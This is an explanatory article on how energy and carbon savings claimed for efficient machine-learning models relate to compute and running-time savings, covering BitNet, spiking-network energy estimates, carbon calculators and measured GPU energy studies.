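# Energy and carbon savings as claims about efficient machine-learning models

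## What compute, energy and carbon measure in an efficiency claim

Training and running a machine-learning model both use electricity, and most power grids emit greenhouse gases in producing it. Researchers and companies that present a more efficient model, meaning one that does the same work with less calculation or in less time, therefore often add that it saves energy or carbon. A typical claim is that a new model matches the old one's accuracy, trains in 30% less time, and saves 30% of the energy and carbon. The energy and carbon savings could be separate benefits, or they could be the time saving converted into other units, in which case they add no information.

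In *Carbon-Taxed Transformers*, Alam, Roy and colleagues (2026) compress language models that work with program code. They report up to 49 times less memory use, running times up to ten times shorter and up to 81% lower CO2 emissions. The 81% comes from a code-writing model that caused about 34.5 grams of emissions over the full test, compared with about 6.7 grams for its compressed version. Judging such a figure requires knowing what compute, energy and carbon each measure and how one leads to the next.

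### The quantities

Compute is the amount of calculation a model needs. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that make up most of a neural network's work. They can calculate this count from the model's design before running it, and the count does not depend on the machine. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (Dainelli, Mozaffari and colleagues, 2026) recommends using the count to compare candidate designs, but adds that a count that ignores the hardware does not convert directly into energy or carbon.

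Running time is how long a specified machine takes to do the work. It depends on the compute and on how many operations per second the machine performs in practice, which can be far below its rated maximum. When several processors share a job, researchers often report GPU-hours, which are the number of graphics processors (the chips that do much of this work) multiplied by the hours they run.

Power is the rate at which a machine draws electricity, measured in watts, and energy is the total it uses over time. A machine that draws one kilowatt for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh). The two are easy to confuse, but a chip that draws half the power and takes twice as long saves no energy. Böhm, Weigell and colleagues (2026) reviewed 181 sources in *Measuring and Optimizing Energy Efficiency in ICT* and found that some studies report power while others report energy or carbon, and that they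 start from different baselines, which makes their results hard to compare.

A data centre also uses electricity for cooling and for converting the supply to the right voltage. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the centre's total energy divided by the energy its computers use, so a PUE of 1.2 means the centre uses a fifth more energy than its computers alone. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives 2020 PUEs of 1.59 for the American average and 1.11 for one of Google's data centres in Iowa.

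Carbon intensity is the emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity, usually given in grams of CO2-equivalent. This unit converts methane and other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Carbon intensity depends on how the grid's electricity is generated. In *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*, Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020) give 820 grams for coal and 24 for hydroelectricity, counting emissions over the whole life of each source. A new training method changes neither carbon intensity nor PUE. Dainelli and colleagues class both as external factors, because they are properties of the grid and the building and nobody measures them during a run.

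Embodied emissions come from making the hardware and, in most definitions, disposing of it. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*, a method for scoring the emissions of software, assigns each job a share of these emissions based on the fraction of the machine's life and the fraction of its capacity that the job reserves. In its worked example, a device with embodied emissions of 1,000 kg and an expected life of four years adds about 28 grams for each hour of use.

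### The chain from compute to carbon

Two formulas connect these quantities:

energy = average power × running time × PUE

emissions = energy × carbon intensity + a share of embodied emissions

Patterson and colleagues use the same chain for the electricity and leave out hardware manufacture. One of their examples is the training of Transformer (Big), an early and influential translation model, on eight P100 graphics processors in an average American data centre. The training takes about 1.61 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each chip performs 6.7 trillion operations per second, about a third of its peak of 19 trillion, so the eight need about 300,000 seconds, or 84 hours. Each chip, together with the memory, fans and other parts that serve it, draws 296 watts on average. The eight therefore draw 2.37 kW and use 199 kWh over the run. A PUE of 1.59 raises this to 316 kWh, and at 429 grams per kilowatt-hour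 the emissions are about 136 kg.

In a made-up example, a baseline training run takes 100 hours at an average of 10 kW, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. A new method reaches the same accuracy with 30% fewer operations. The machine performs operations at the same rate and draws the same power, so the new run takes 70 hours.

| | Baseline | New method | Change |
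|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (baseline = 100) | 100 | 70 | −30% |
| Running time | 100 hours | 70 hours | −30% |
| Energy at the computers | 1,000 kWh | 700 kWh | −30% |
| Energy with PUE | 1,200 kWh | 840 kWh | −30% |
| Emissions from electricity | 480 kg | 336 kg | −30% |

Embodied emissions would follow the same pattern. If the job had sole use of a machine like the one in the Green Software Foundation's example, its share would be about 2.9 kg for 100 hours and 2.0 kg for 70, again 30% less. The emissions from manufacturing the machine have already occurred, however long the job runs.

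Every row falls by 30% because only the number of operations changed. Speed, power, PUE and carbon intensity stayed the same, so they cancel when the new figures are divided by the old ones. Böhm and colleagues describe three ratios that make it easy to check whether a real case is like this. Speedup is the old running time divided by the new one, Powerup is the old average power divided by the new, and Greenup is the old energy divided by the new. With PUE constant, Greenup equals Speedup times Powerup. In the example, Speedup is 1.43 and Powerup is exactly 1, so Greenup is also 1.43 and the energy saving comes entirely from the shorter running time.

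A cut in operations can bring a smaller percentage cut in energy. Patterson and colleagues also report on Evolved Transformer (Medium), which reaches the accuracy of Transformer (Big) with 36% fewer operations. On the same type of chip in the same data centre, it took only about 9% less time, because the chips performed fewer operations per second. It also drew about 8% less power. Speedup and Powerup were each about 1.09, Greenup was about 1.19, and energy fell 16%, from 221 to 185 kWh. Emissions also fell 16%, since both runs used the same electricity supply. Estimating the energy saving from the operation count alone would have given 36%, more than twice the actual figure.

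### What counts as the same task

A percentage saving compares two systems that do the same job, so whoever reports the saving has to define that job. Life cycle assessment, the standard method for adding up a product's environmental impacts from raw materials to disposal, uses the term "functional unit" for the useful output being compared, such as a thousand answers of equal quality. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that machine learning should adopt the method. Their examples of functional units include a set of trained models and a batch of processed queries. They note that OpenAI and Google have both published energy figures for their services, but that the figures are hard to compare because it is unclear what work each one covers.

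Equal quality is the easiest part of an efficiency comparison to overlook. The 81% figure from Alam and colleagues compares an original model that solved 15.2% of a set of programming problems with a compressed version that solved 9.6%. If emissions on those problems fell by the same 81%, the saving per solved problem would be about 69%. That is still large, but a user who needs working programs would care about the smaller number.

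The other choice is the system boundary, the list of activities the measurement covers. The example above includes only a single training run and the building that houses it. It leaves out data preparation, failed runs, and all later use of the model. Fernandez and colleagues include much more. For each unit of output, they count the energy or carbon of producing it, plus a share of hardware manufacture, plus the total for all experiments and training divided by the number of outputs the model will ever produce. A method that cuts the energy or carbon of training by 30% would lower only the last of these terms.

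Estimates of the energy used to train the same model can differ because they count different equipment. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimate that training Transformer (Big) took 201 kWh, while Patterson and colleagues estimate 316 kWh. Both assume eight P100 chips, 84 hours and nearly the same PUE, but the earlier estimate uses a power draw of about 1.5 kW and the later one 2.4 kW. Strubell and colleagues counted graphics processors, main processors and memory, and took their readings on a different graphics card. The later figure also includes fans and network equipment. It is unclear how much of the gap each difference explains, but a 30% saving could appear or disappear if developers measured a new model one way and took the baseline from a paper that had measured it the other way. The Green Software Foundation rules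 this out in its scoring by requiring the same method, assumptions and functional unit for the baseline and the improved system.

### Efficiency, saving and total use

Even when the task and the boundary are fixed, "this method uses less energy" can mean different things. It can be a claim about efficiency, that each task takes less energy than it did before. It can be a claim about a saving, that the work took less energy than a stated alternative would have taken. Or it can mean that total energy use has fallen.

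Suppose a laboratory did ten training runs last year with an old method and fifteen this year with a new one, because runs are now cheaper. Each run takes 840 kWh instead of 1,200, so efficiency has improved by 30%. The fifteen runs used 12,600 kWh. They would have used 18,000 kWh with the old method, so the laboratory can report a saving of 5,400 kWh. Its electricity use has still risen by 5% from last year's 12,000 kWh. All of these statements are true, but the saving assumes that the laboratory would otherwise have done fifteen runs with the old method. If it would have done only ten, the new method saved no energy that year, and the laboratory used an extra 600 kWh to train five more models.

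*Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes relative reduction, which is less energy, carbon or water per computation or query, from absolute reduction, which is a fall in total use across the whole system over time. A paper that compares two models on a benchmark can establish a relative reduction but not an absolute one, because it has no data on how often people will run the model.

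### Where the debate began

Strubell and colleagues (2019) brought the emissions of machine learning to the field's attention. They sampled the power of several language models during short training runs, multiplied it by published training times and a PUE of 1.58, and converted the result with an average American emissions factor. They estimated 192 pounds (87 kg) of CO2-equivalent for Transformer (Big) and a vastly larger figure, which other researchers later disputed, for an automated search for a better architecture. In *Green AI* (2019), Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues asked researchers to report efficiency alongside accuracy. They looked at 60 papers from three leading conferences and found that between 75% and 90% of those at each conference aimed at better accuracy. Of the 100 papers that Henderson and colleagues sampled from the 2019 NeurIPS conference, 45 measured running time, 17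 gave some measure of compute, one measured energy, and none gave a carbon figure.

Since then, most people in the debate have agreed that researchers should report something but disagreed about what. Schwartz and colleagues prefer a count of operations, which stays the same from one laboratory to the next. Henderson and colleagues want researchers to record energy use while an experiment runs and to publish carbon figures with it. Patterson and colleagues would make both energy and emissions key measures of a model. *AI-CARE* (2026) proposes a standard format that shows accuracy, energy and carbon side by side. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) calls CO2 reporting "a vital first step" but warns that using it to judge the efficiency of research may penalise people in countries with less clean grids. Fernandez and colleagues think any figure for a single stage is too narrow and ask for figures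 that cover the whole life cycle.

Researchers also dispute how much efficiency can achieve. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) states the optimistic forecast in its title. *Efficiency Is Not Enough* argues that saving compute does not necessarily save energy, and that saving energy does not necessarily reduce carbon emissions. Gujral and colleagues go further, and would put the burden of proof on those who want more data centres to show that total use will fall.

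## When an energy or carbon figure only restates a compute figure

In the made-up training run above, compute, energy and emissions each fell by 30%. A paper could present these as three findings. The argument that they are a single finding, which can be called the independence argument, has four steps:

1. A result is separate from the results already reported only if, given those results, it could have come out differently.
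2. Many papers obtain energy by multiplying operations or hours by a constant, and carbon by multiplying that energy by another constant.
3. The constants cancel, as they did in the example, so the percentage savings are identical by construction.
4. Listing those percentages as further benefits counts one finding several times.

Suppose the laboratory in the example never read a meter. The new method needs 70 operations for every 100 in the baseline, and the laboratory assumes that each hundredth of the baseline's compute uses 12 kWh. That gives 1,200 kWh for the baseline and 840 kWh for the new method. At 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, emissions are 480 and 336 kg. If the true figure were 24 kWh, the totals would double and the saving would still be 30%. If the machine drew more power with the new method, so that a meter would have shown 900 kWh instead of 840, the true saving would be 25% but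 the calculated saving would still be 30%. Operations can be counted without a run, so the laboratory could have calculated the 30% savings in compute, energy and carbon before running either method.

Even when the energy and compute savings are the same percentage, the energy saving can be a separate result, depending on how the laboratory got the number. It would be one if the laboratory had metered both runs and found 1,200 and 840 kWh, because the readings could have shown a different saving.

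### What the common calculations leave out

| Calculation | The percentage saving always equals | What it ignores or holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Operations × joules per operation | the saving in operations | memory traffic, idle power, how busy the chip is |
| Hours × rated chip power | the saving in running time | changes in power draw |
| Energy × one carbon intensity | the saving in energy | where and when the work runs |

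The usual figures for the energy used per operation come from a 2014 survey by the chip designer Mark Horowitz. On chips with 45-nanometre features, already an old generation in 2014, a multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an addition uses 0.9. These figures cover only the arithmetic. A processor also uses energy to fetch numbers from memory and while it waits for them.

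*AI-CARE* contains a fuller formula, with one term for operations, one for memory accesses and one for static power (the power a device draws regardless of the work) multiplied by running time. In the example, the computers used 1,000 kWh before cooling. If arithmetic used 300 kWh of that, memory 400 and static power 300, then a 30% cut in operations alone would save 90 kWh, or 9%. The saving reaches 30% only if memory traffic and running time also fall by 30%, and calculating energy from operations alone assumes that they do. Such a calculation also gives the same energy for a chip that works near its peak speed and for one that spends most of its time waiting, although the slower run draws static power for longer.

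Calculations from running time avoid part of this problem, since slow memory and idle processors make a job take longer. *Towards energy-efficient Deep Learning* (Mehlin, Schacht and Lanquillon, 2023) gives the standard formula, which multiplies the hardware's maximum power by the number of devices and the hours of training. The online calculator ML CO2 Impact works in much the same way, using the chip's rated power. The formula assumes that a chip draws that power throughout, whether or not it is busy. Another calculator, Green Algorithms, scales the rated power by how busy the chip is and adds memory and PUE. This is an improvement, but if a user enters the same settings for both models, the energy saving will still only restate the time saving.

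Estimates scaled by usage can also mislead. In *How to use model architecture and training environment*, del Rey, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on several machines and compared these estimates with the power the chips drew. The estimates were too high on a local workstation and too low in a cloud environment, which would distort a comparison between the two.

Converting energy to carbon is simpler. Users of ML CO2 Impact enter the region where the work runs, while other tools look it up. If the region is the same for both models and the tool uses a single carbon intensity for it, the percentage saving in carbon must equal the percentage saving in energy. The two savings can differ in practice because the carbon intensity of real grids varies by place and hour.

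### A carbon ranking that is an energy ranking

*AI-CARE* samples energy use during a run wherever the hardware has a monitor, and uses its formula for converting operations into energy only where there is none. Its energy figures can therefore provide information that a compute figure does not.

The carbon figures add no information to the energy figures. In the experiments, which cover several types of image classifier on five datasets, every emission figure is the energy multiplied by 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. The main graphs plot accuracy against carbon, and plotting energy instead would change only the axis labels.

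The same holds for the combined score, which ranks models on performance and carbon together. The score first rescales emissions so that the cleanest model in the set gets 0 and the dirtiest gets 1. With energy E and intensity c, the rescaled value is

(cE − cE_min) / (cE_max − cE_min) = (E − E_min) / (E_max − E_min)

and c disappears. The scores would be the same on a grid that emitted 40 grams or 800. The paper's claim that carbon-aware benchmarking changes the ranking of models is true when the alternative is a ranking by accuracy alone. A ranking by accuracy and energy would have changed it in exactly the same way.

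The carbon intensity is deliberately fixed so that results from different places and times are comparable. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the carbon figure a constant multiple of the energy figure.

### The estimated energy of BitNet

BitNet is a family of language models from Microsoft Research whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can take only two or three values. Later versions use −1, 0 and 1. Instead of multiplying a number by one of these weights, the model can add it, subtract it or skip it, so in principle it needs few multiplications.

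*BitNet* (2023) estimated the resulting energy saving from a fixed energy per addition and per multiplication, and later reports on the BitNet family kept this method. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) gives a 71.4-fold saving in the arithmetic energy of matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model. The constants appear in the *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025). On a 7-nanometre chip, a 16-bit addition uses 0.16 picojoules, a 16-bit multiplication 0.34, and an 8-bit integer addition 0.007. A conventional model needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 0.50 picojoules, and dividing this by 0.007 gives 71.4. The saving is calculated from chip constants, so running either model could not have changed it.

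Ma and colleagues compare their two-billion-parameter BitNet with five conventional models of similar size. Against one of them, Qwen2.5 1.5B, the figures are:

| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | BitNet b1.58 2B4T | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, excluding embeddings | 2.6 GB | 0.4 GB | 6.5 |
| Time per token on a laptop processor | 65 ms | 29 ms | 2.2 |
| Energy (estimated) | 0.347 J | 0.028 J | 12.4 |

The time comes from a test on a laptop. The energy figure is calculated from the constants and covers the arithmetic in matrix multiplication for 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The table marks the energy figure as an estimate, but the abstract lists lower energy consumption next to memory and speed without marking it as one.

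For the five conventional models, the energy row adds almost nothing to the memory row. Dividing energy by memory gives between 0.129 and 0.135 joules per gigabyte for all five. Each weight in these models takes up two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition per token, so both rows mostly reflect the number of weights. Qwen's 2.6 GB hold about 1.3 billion weights. Multiplying that number by 512 tokens and 0.50 picojoules gives 0.33 joules, close to the 0.347 in the table.

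The estimate also applies to hardware that the models do not yet run on. Ma and colleagues say that current graphics processors are not well designed for such models, and that their own software has to unpack the compressed weights before each multiplication. *1-bit AI Infra* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes software for running BitNet models on ordinary processors. One of its routines also performs the multiplications that the estimate leaves out, because it restores each weight to its original value and then multiplies and adds in the usual way.

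Wang and colleagues also report energy per token on two computers, comparing their software with a standard program that runs the models at 16-bit precision. Their software used 55% to 70% less energy on an Apple desktop and 72% to 82% less on an Intel laptop. Expressed as a factor, like the earlier claim, the reduction is 2.2 to 5.6. They do not describe the measuring instrument, but they cannot have calculated energy by multiplying running time by a constant. On the Apple machine, the largest model ran 5.1 times as fast but energy per token fell only by a factor of 3.3, so average power rose by about half. The energy saving is therefore an additional result, which could not have been worked out from the speed figures alone. It is also large enough to be useful, so 71.4 is an odd figure to lead with.

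### Spiking neural networks

Deriving energy from operation counts is most common in research on spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons exchange brief on-or-off pulses, called spikes, over a series of time steps. A neuron adds a weight to a running total when it receives a spike and does little computation otherwise. Researchers hope to run these networks using little energy on neuromorphic chips, which are designed to process spikes.

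*Brain-Inspired Multimodal Spiking Neural Network for Image-Text Retrieval* (2026) sets out the usual formulas, with Horowitz's constants:

conventional network: energy = 4.6 pJ × operations

spiking network: energy = 0.9 pJ × time steps × firing rate × operations

The 4.6 picojoules is the energy used by a multiplication and an addition, and the 0.9 is the energy used by an addition alone. The firing rate is the average share of neurons that spike in a time step. Dividing the first formula by the second gives an energy advantage of 5.1 / (time steps × firing rate).

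These formulas always give a spiking network with five or fewer time steps a lower energy figure than a conventional network of the same design. Even if every neuron fired at every step, five additions would use 4.5 picojoules, slightly less than the conventional network's 4.6. The firing rate affects only the size of the calculated saving, so a saving is guaranteed before the network is trained.

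*Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026) gives both factors behind its spiking network's estimated energy advantage of about 70 times: 13.6 times fewer operations and 5.1 times less energy per operation. The 13.6 is a finding about the network, since a different network might have fired more often. The 5.1 is only the ratio of two energies per operation, 4.6 and 0.9, so a reader who knows the 13.6 learns nothing more about the network from the 70.

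Oh and Lee (*SpikeBill*, 2026) surveyed 17 papers on spiking transformers and language models and found that 13 used this method or a close variant. None reported a measurement on neuromorphic hardware. Oh and Lee then built a simulator that also counts the energy for reading weights from memory, sending spikes between cores and keeping the chips powered. For three published image classifiers, simulated on a system of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, the energy was 30 to 78 times higher than the papers' estimates. Most of the increase comes from memory. Each spike that reaches a neuron makes the chip read a weight, and the whole event uses about 23 picojoules, whereas the papers count 0.9.

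The simulation also reversed a ranking. The papers' estimates are 4.5 millijoules per image for a model called SDT V1 and 7.5 for Spikingformer, while the simulated figures are 353 and 317. The reversal comes from how operations are counted, not from memory or static power. When Oh and Lee count spikes the way a chip would process them and keep the old constant of 0.9, they get 8.5 and 7.4 millijoules. Any error in an operation count carries over into the energy figure derived from it.

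These simulated figures are uncertain too. The energy constants for Loihi 2 are based on a single published workload, and when Oh and Lee used them to predict the power of an audio program, their prediction was 11 to 22 times too low. Under the most favourable assumptions, the three models would still need at least 10 to 26 times as much energy as the published estimates. The simulation does not show that spiking networks use more energy than conventional ones, because Oh and Lee did not recalculate the energy use of the conventional networks.

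In *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) recalculated both sides of the comparison between spiking and conventional networks. They argue that a spiking network should be compared with a quantized network, a conventional network that stores its signals in a few bits, because a three-bit number can hold the same information as a neuron that sends between zero and five spikes over five time steps. They also count the energy used to move data. This tends to favour the conventional network, which fetches each weight once, while a spiking network may fetch it again at every spike. Under typical conditions for neuromorphic hardware, they find that a spiking network with five time steps uses less energy only if its firing rate is below 5.7%, whereas the usual formulas would give it the advantage at any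 firing rate.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, use another energy model that includes memory and similarly conclude that quantized networks may be at least as efficient as spiking ones. Both analyses are calculations, not measurements. But their results depend on network properties that could have favoured either side, so they can at least test whether spiking networks save energy.

Delimpasis, Moraiti and colleagues (2026), in *NAVIR*, give both kinds of figure for a speech recogniser that also reads lips and runs on a neuromorphic chip called Akida. From operation counts, they estimate that the spiking version of their lip-reading model uses 13 times less energy than the conventional version, and that the conventional version uses 4.8 and 37.8 times less than two earlier lip readers. The last two numbers are ratios of operations, since every entry in the energy column is the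 operation count multiplied by 1.85 picojoules. The new model is also less accurate than the earlier ones, getting 35% of words wrong on unfamiliar speakers compared with their 10% to 11%.

They then connected a power meter to a small Raspberry Pi computer with the Akida chip attached. The lip-reading model used 4.9 times less energy per inference on the chip than on the computer's own processor. The full model, with both sound and video, showed no gain, using 0.0894 milliwatt-hours on the chip and 0.0866 on the processor. The chip's software had split the larger model into 22 passes instead of 5, which slowed it greatly, an effect that an operation count could not have revealed. These measurements don't refute the estimated factor of 13, because that estimate compares a spiking network with a conventional one, while these tests run the same converted network on two devices.

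Even the factor of 4.9 depends on Delimpasis and colleagues subtracting the computer's idle power, which is most of the total. With idle power included, their readings imply an advantage of about 1.6 times for the lip-reading model, and for the full model the chip uses about three times as much energy per inference as the processor. Subtracting idle power makes sense if the computer would be on anyway.

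Some authors label their estimates more carefully. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) says that its energy figures "should be read as a proxy rather than as a measurement" and do not establish an advantage over conventional networks.

### Whether a derived figure is still worth reporting

One objection to the independence argument is that readers can learn the absolute size of a saving from a derived figure, but not from a percentage. A 30% saving could be a few cents' worth of electricity or the output of a power station, while a figure of 360 kWh and 144 kg of emissions per training run gives the actual amount.

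This is correct and consistent with the argument. But the added information is about the laboratory's machine and its electricity supply, and would be the same for any method that saved 30%. The figure's accuracy also depends on the constant used to calculate it. An estimate that counts only arithmetic can be wrong by orders of magnitude. At 0.50 picojoules per weight, a conventional model with seven billion weights would need 3.5 millijoules per token. Wang and colleagues report about 3 joules on the Apple machine and 11 on the Intel one, roughly 900 and 3,200 times more. Differences between chip generations can explain only a small part of that gap.

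Calculators that start from running time are more accurate, but still sometimes inaccurate. When del Rey and colleagues compared them with measured training energy, ML CO2 Impact was always too high, and Green Algorithms was usually too high but sometimes too low. Their typical errors were 159 and 133 kilojoules, respectively. Measuring a short stretch of each run and extrapolating to the whole reduced the error to about 7 kilojoules. Power usually stabilizes within ten passes through the training data, so measuring five more passes was enough. A laboratory can therefore often estimate training energy from a short measurement. If it does this for both of the methods it is comparing, it can check whether the energy saving matches the compute saving.

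The other objection is that a consequence can be a real benefit even if it follows automatically. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, saving 360 kWh cuts the bill by $36, and that saving is real even though it is a multiple of the kilowatt-hours. Different people also benefit in different ways. The researcher gets the model sooner, the employer pays less, and everyone gains from lower emissions. An author who mentions all three is not necessarily counting the same benefit twice.

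Treating compute, energy and carbon figures as separate evidence can count the same saving more than once. Suppose a reviewer scores methods on accuracy, compute, energy and carbon, with equal weight for each. If the last three are multiples of one another, a method that cuts operations gets credit three times for the same saving, and accuracy counts for a quarter of the score instead of half. Agreement between the figures can also make a claim look better supported than it is. If energy and carbon savings of 30% were both calculated from a 30% cut in operations, and the machine saved only 9% of its energy in practice, both figures would be wrong for the same reason.

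A saving is therefore a benefit if it occurs and someone values it, but it is an additional result only if the researchers checked something that their other findings had left open. A lower electricity bill can be a benefit without being an additional result, if there is good reason to trust the multiplier. The meter reading for the full speech recogniser on the Akida chip was an additional result, but it showed no benefit over the ordinary processor. The laboratory in the example could fairly write that its method needs 30% fewer operations, which should save about 360 kWh and 144 kg per run if power and speed stay the same. To claim an energy saving as a second finding, it would have to measure the energy of both runs.

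## What measured energy shows that operation counts and running time do not

Measuring the energy of both runs takes more effort than counting their operations or timing them, and is only worth doing if it might give a different answer. The measured saving often differs by a large factor from an estimate based on operation counts. Estimates based on running time are much more accurate, except when the two runs draw different amounts of power, for example because they use different settings or numbers of chips.

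### Why equal operation counts can use different energy

A graphics processor has thousands of arithmetic units that work at the same time. If a task divides evenly among them, a thousand operations can take about as long as one. If it divides badly, many units sit idle while the chip keeps drawing static power, and the task uses more energy for the same number of operations.

*Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (Asperti, Evangelista and Marzolla, 2021) compared the running times of dense and convolutional layers that each needed exactly 327.68 million operations. Dense layers use each weight once per input, while convolutional layers slide a small grid of weights (the kernel) across an image and reuse it at every position. On a laptop graphics processor, the dense layer took 6.40 milliseconds and a convolutional layer working on a 4 × 4 image took 0.45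 milliseconds, about 14 times less.

They proposed a corrected count, called α-FLOPs, which multiplies the ordinary count by

α = ((S_K + β(S − S_K)) / S)^γ

Here S is the number of positions in the image, S_K starts at 1 and grows slowly with kernel size, and β and γ are constants that the user fits to timings from a particular chip. Because β is small (0.02 or less on the chip tested), operations spread over many positions count for much less than operations at a single position.

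In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) repeated the experiments on an RTX 4090, a desktop processor with 16 times as many cores. Everything ran about ten times faster, but layers with equal operation counts still took different times. When they enlarged the kernel and shrank the image to keep the count constant, running time rose steeply. As the image grew wider, running time stayed nearly level and then jumped at widths such as 164 and 328. Layers whose number of output channels (the values computed at each position) was a multiple of four ran 17% to 20% faster than the others, so adding a few operations could make a layer faster.

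Estimates using the α-FLOPs correction were within about 5% of the measured times in one experiment but too low in most of the others, in one case by about half. Barba Roque and Cruz had to guess parts of the original method because Asperti and colleagues had not published their timing and fitting code, so those guesses may explain some of the poor fit. Both studies measured time, not energy, but they show that an operation count is a poor guide to running time and therefore to any energy figure that depends on running time.

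Memory access is another reason for the differences. The dense layer in the original experiment has 164 million weights, while the fastest convolutional layer has 10 million. Across the four convolutional layers that Asperti and colleagues timed, running time is almost proportional to the number of weights, at 39 to 44 trillionths of a second per weight. They attribute the speedup to parallelism, but the time needed to fetch weights fits these figures at least as well.

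Fetching data also uses far more energy than arithmetic. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* puts one access to main memory at 1,300 picojoules, about 6,000 times the 0.21 picojoules for one 16-bit operation. It cites an automated search that found models that ran faster even though they used 2.4 times as many operations. It also reports that machine learning accounted for 70% to 80% of Google's floating-point operations but only 10% to 15% of its energy, partly because arithmetic uses so little energy.

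In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy that Nvidia's H100 and B200 processors used to run 46 generative models in 1,858 configurations. Some of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token. One version of Qwen 3 uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights per token, so it needs fewer operations than a conventional Qwen 3 that uses all 32 billion of its weights. But it used more energy per token, because storing all its weights takes more processors. A smaller mixture uses 3 billion weights per token, about a tenth as many as the conventional model, but cut energy per token by a factor of only 3.6.

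Numerical precision changes energy without changing the operation count. Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and need simpler circuits. *CARB* (2026) measured image classifiers and found that precision alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of up to 1.37. Lower precision can also add work, because the processor has to convert and rescale numbers.

Batch size is the number of inputs a model processes together. With a larger batch, the chip loads each weight once and uses it for more inputs, and fewer of its arithmetic units stand idle. When Chung and colleagues ran the conventional Qwen 3 on conversations, it used 0.209 joules per token with a batch size of 128 and 0.151 with 512. That is a 28% saving with the same model, task and processor. Over a wider range of batch sizes, the energy per token of some models fell by a factor of three to five.

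Lowering a processor's clock speed, the rate at which it steps through its work, has two opposing effects on energy use. The power used for computing is roughly proportional to the clock speed multiplied by the square of the voltage. Halving the clock speed doubles the running time, so on its own it would leave the energy used for computing unchanged. But a slower chip can also run at a lower voltage, which reduces the energy each operation uses. The slower chip also draws static power for longer, which increases the total. Energy use is therefore usually lowest between the slowest and fastest settings.

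### Measurements across many networks

The combined effect of these factors can be large. del Rey and colleagues trained several image classifiers on the same cloud processor and measured the energy per training image:

| Model | Operations per image (billions) | Training energy per image |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V2 | 0.20 | 0.14 J |
| NASNet Mobile | 0.37 | 0.34 J |
| Xception | 2.96 | 0.34 J |
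| VGG16 | 10.53 | 0.39 J |

VGG16 needs about 50 times as many operations as MobileNet V2 but used only 2.8 times as much energy. Xception needs eight times as many operations as NASNet Mobile but used the same amount of energy.

Studies that correlate operation counts with energy can make the relationship look closer than this. *CARB* reports a correlation of 0.91, and *Green MLOps to Green GenOps* (2025) reports about 0.8. A correlation across models of very different sizes mostly reflects that large models use more energy than small ones. It provides little evidence about whether cutting a model's operations by 30% will cut its energy by 30%. Operation counts work better for comparing similar models. Measurements by Henderson and colleagues, cited by Barba Roque and Cruz, showed little correlation between operations and energy across different designs but a significant one among models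 of the same design.

*Efficiency Is Not Enough* plots running time, number of parameters (weights) and training energy for 423,000 image classifiers, and concludes from the scatter that neither time nor size fully predicts energy. However, most of the energy figures are estimates. According to Tripp, Perr-Sauer and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Energy Consumption and Efficiency of Deep Neural Networks*, the dataset's creators retrained 1% of the networks, measured their energy with sensors on the chips, and then trained another neural network to predict the rest. The plots therefore illustrate the point but are weak evidence for it, since most of the scatter comes from a model's predictions.

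Tripp and colleagues measured the energy used by every run in their own dataset, BUTTER-E. They trained networks made of dense layers on a supercomputer at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, giving each run a node (a single server) to itself. A power meter in the node took a reading every minute. They report 63,527 runs in the abstract but 41,129 in the body of the paper, of which 40,223 had usable data. The networks ranged from 32 weights to about 34 million.

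On graphics processors, energy per training example barely changed until a network had about a million weights, and then rose roughly in proportion to the network's size. A million weights take up about 4 megabytes, and the processors had 6 megabytes of cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. Larger networks didn't fit in the cache, so the chip had to keep fetching weights from main memory.

Tripp and colleagues also compared the energy needed to train networks to the same level of error. Larger networks needed fewer passes through the data, which partly offset the extra work in each pass. The energy needed kept falling as networks grew well beyond the size that required the fewest operations. It was almost always lowest within a factor of two of the size at which the weights, or the other data used in training, overflowed a cache. The network that required the fewest operations was therefore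 too small to use the least energy.

This result applies to small networks on large machines. The nodes with graphics processors drew at least 374 watts when idle, so part of the flat stretch reflects the energy needed to keep a node on for a job that barely uses it. Today's language models are far too large for any cache, so the advice to match a network to the cache does not directly apply to them. The more general finding, that energy depends on where the data is stored as well as on the amount of arithmetic, agrees with the measurements by Chung and colleagues.

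### Saving energy by taking longer

The energy saving differs from the time saving whenever average power changes. Del Rey and colleagues found that VGG16 used the most energy per image, although NASNet Mobile and Xception took longer. VGG16 drew more power because it kept the processor busy 90% of the time.

They also trained MobileNet V2 on a cheap desktop card and on the cloud processor. The cloud processor was almost three times faster, but the desktop card used 32% less energy because it drew 28 watts on average, compared with 149. These readings cover only the graphics processor. If the rest of each computer drew a few tens of watts, the desktop card would lose its advantage, because its computer would run for almost three times as long.

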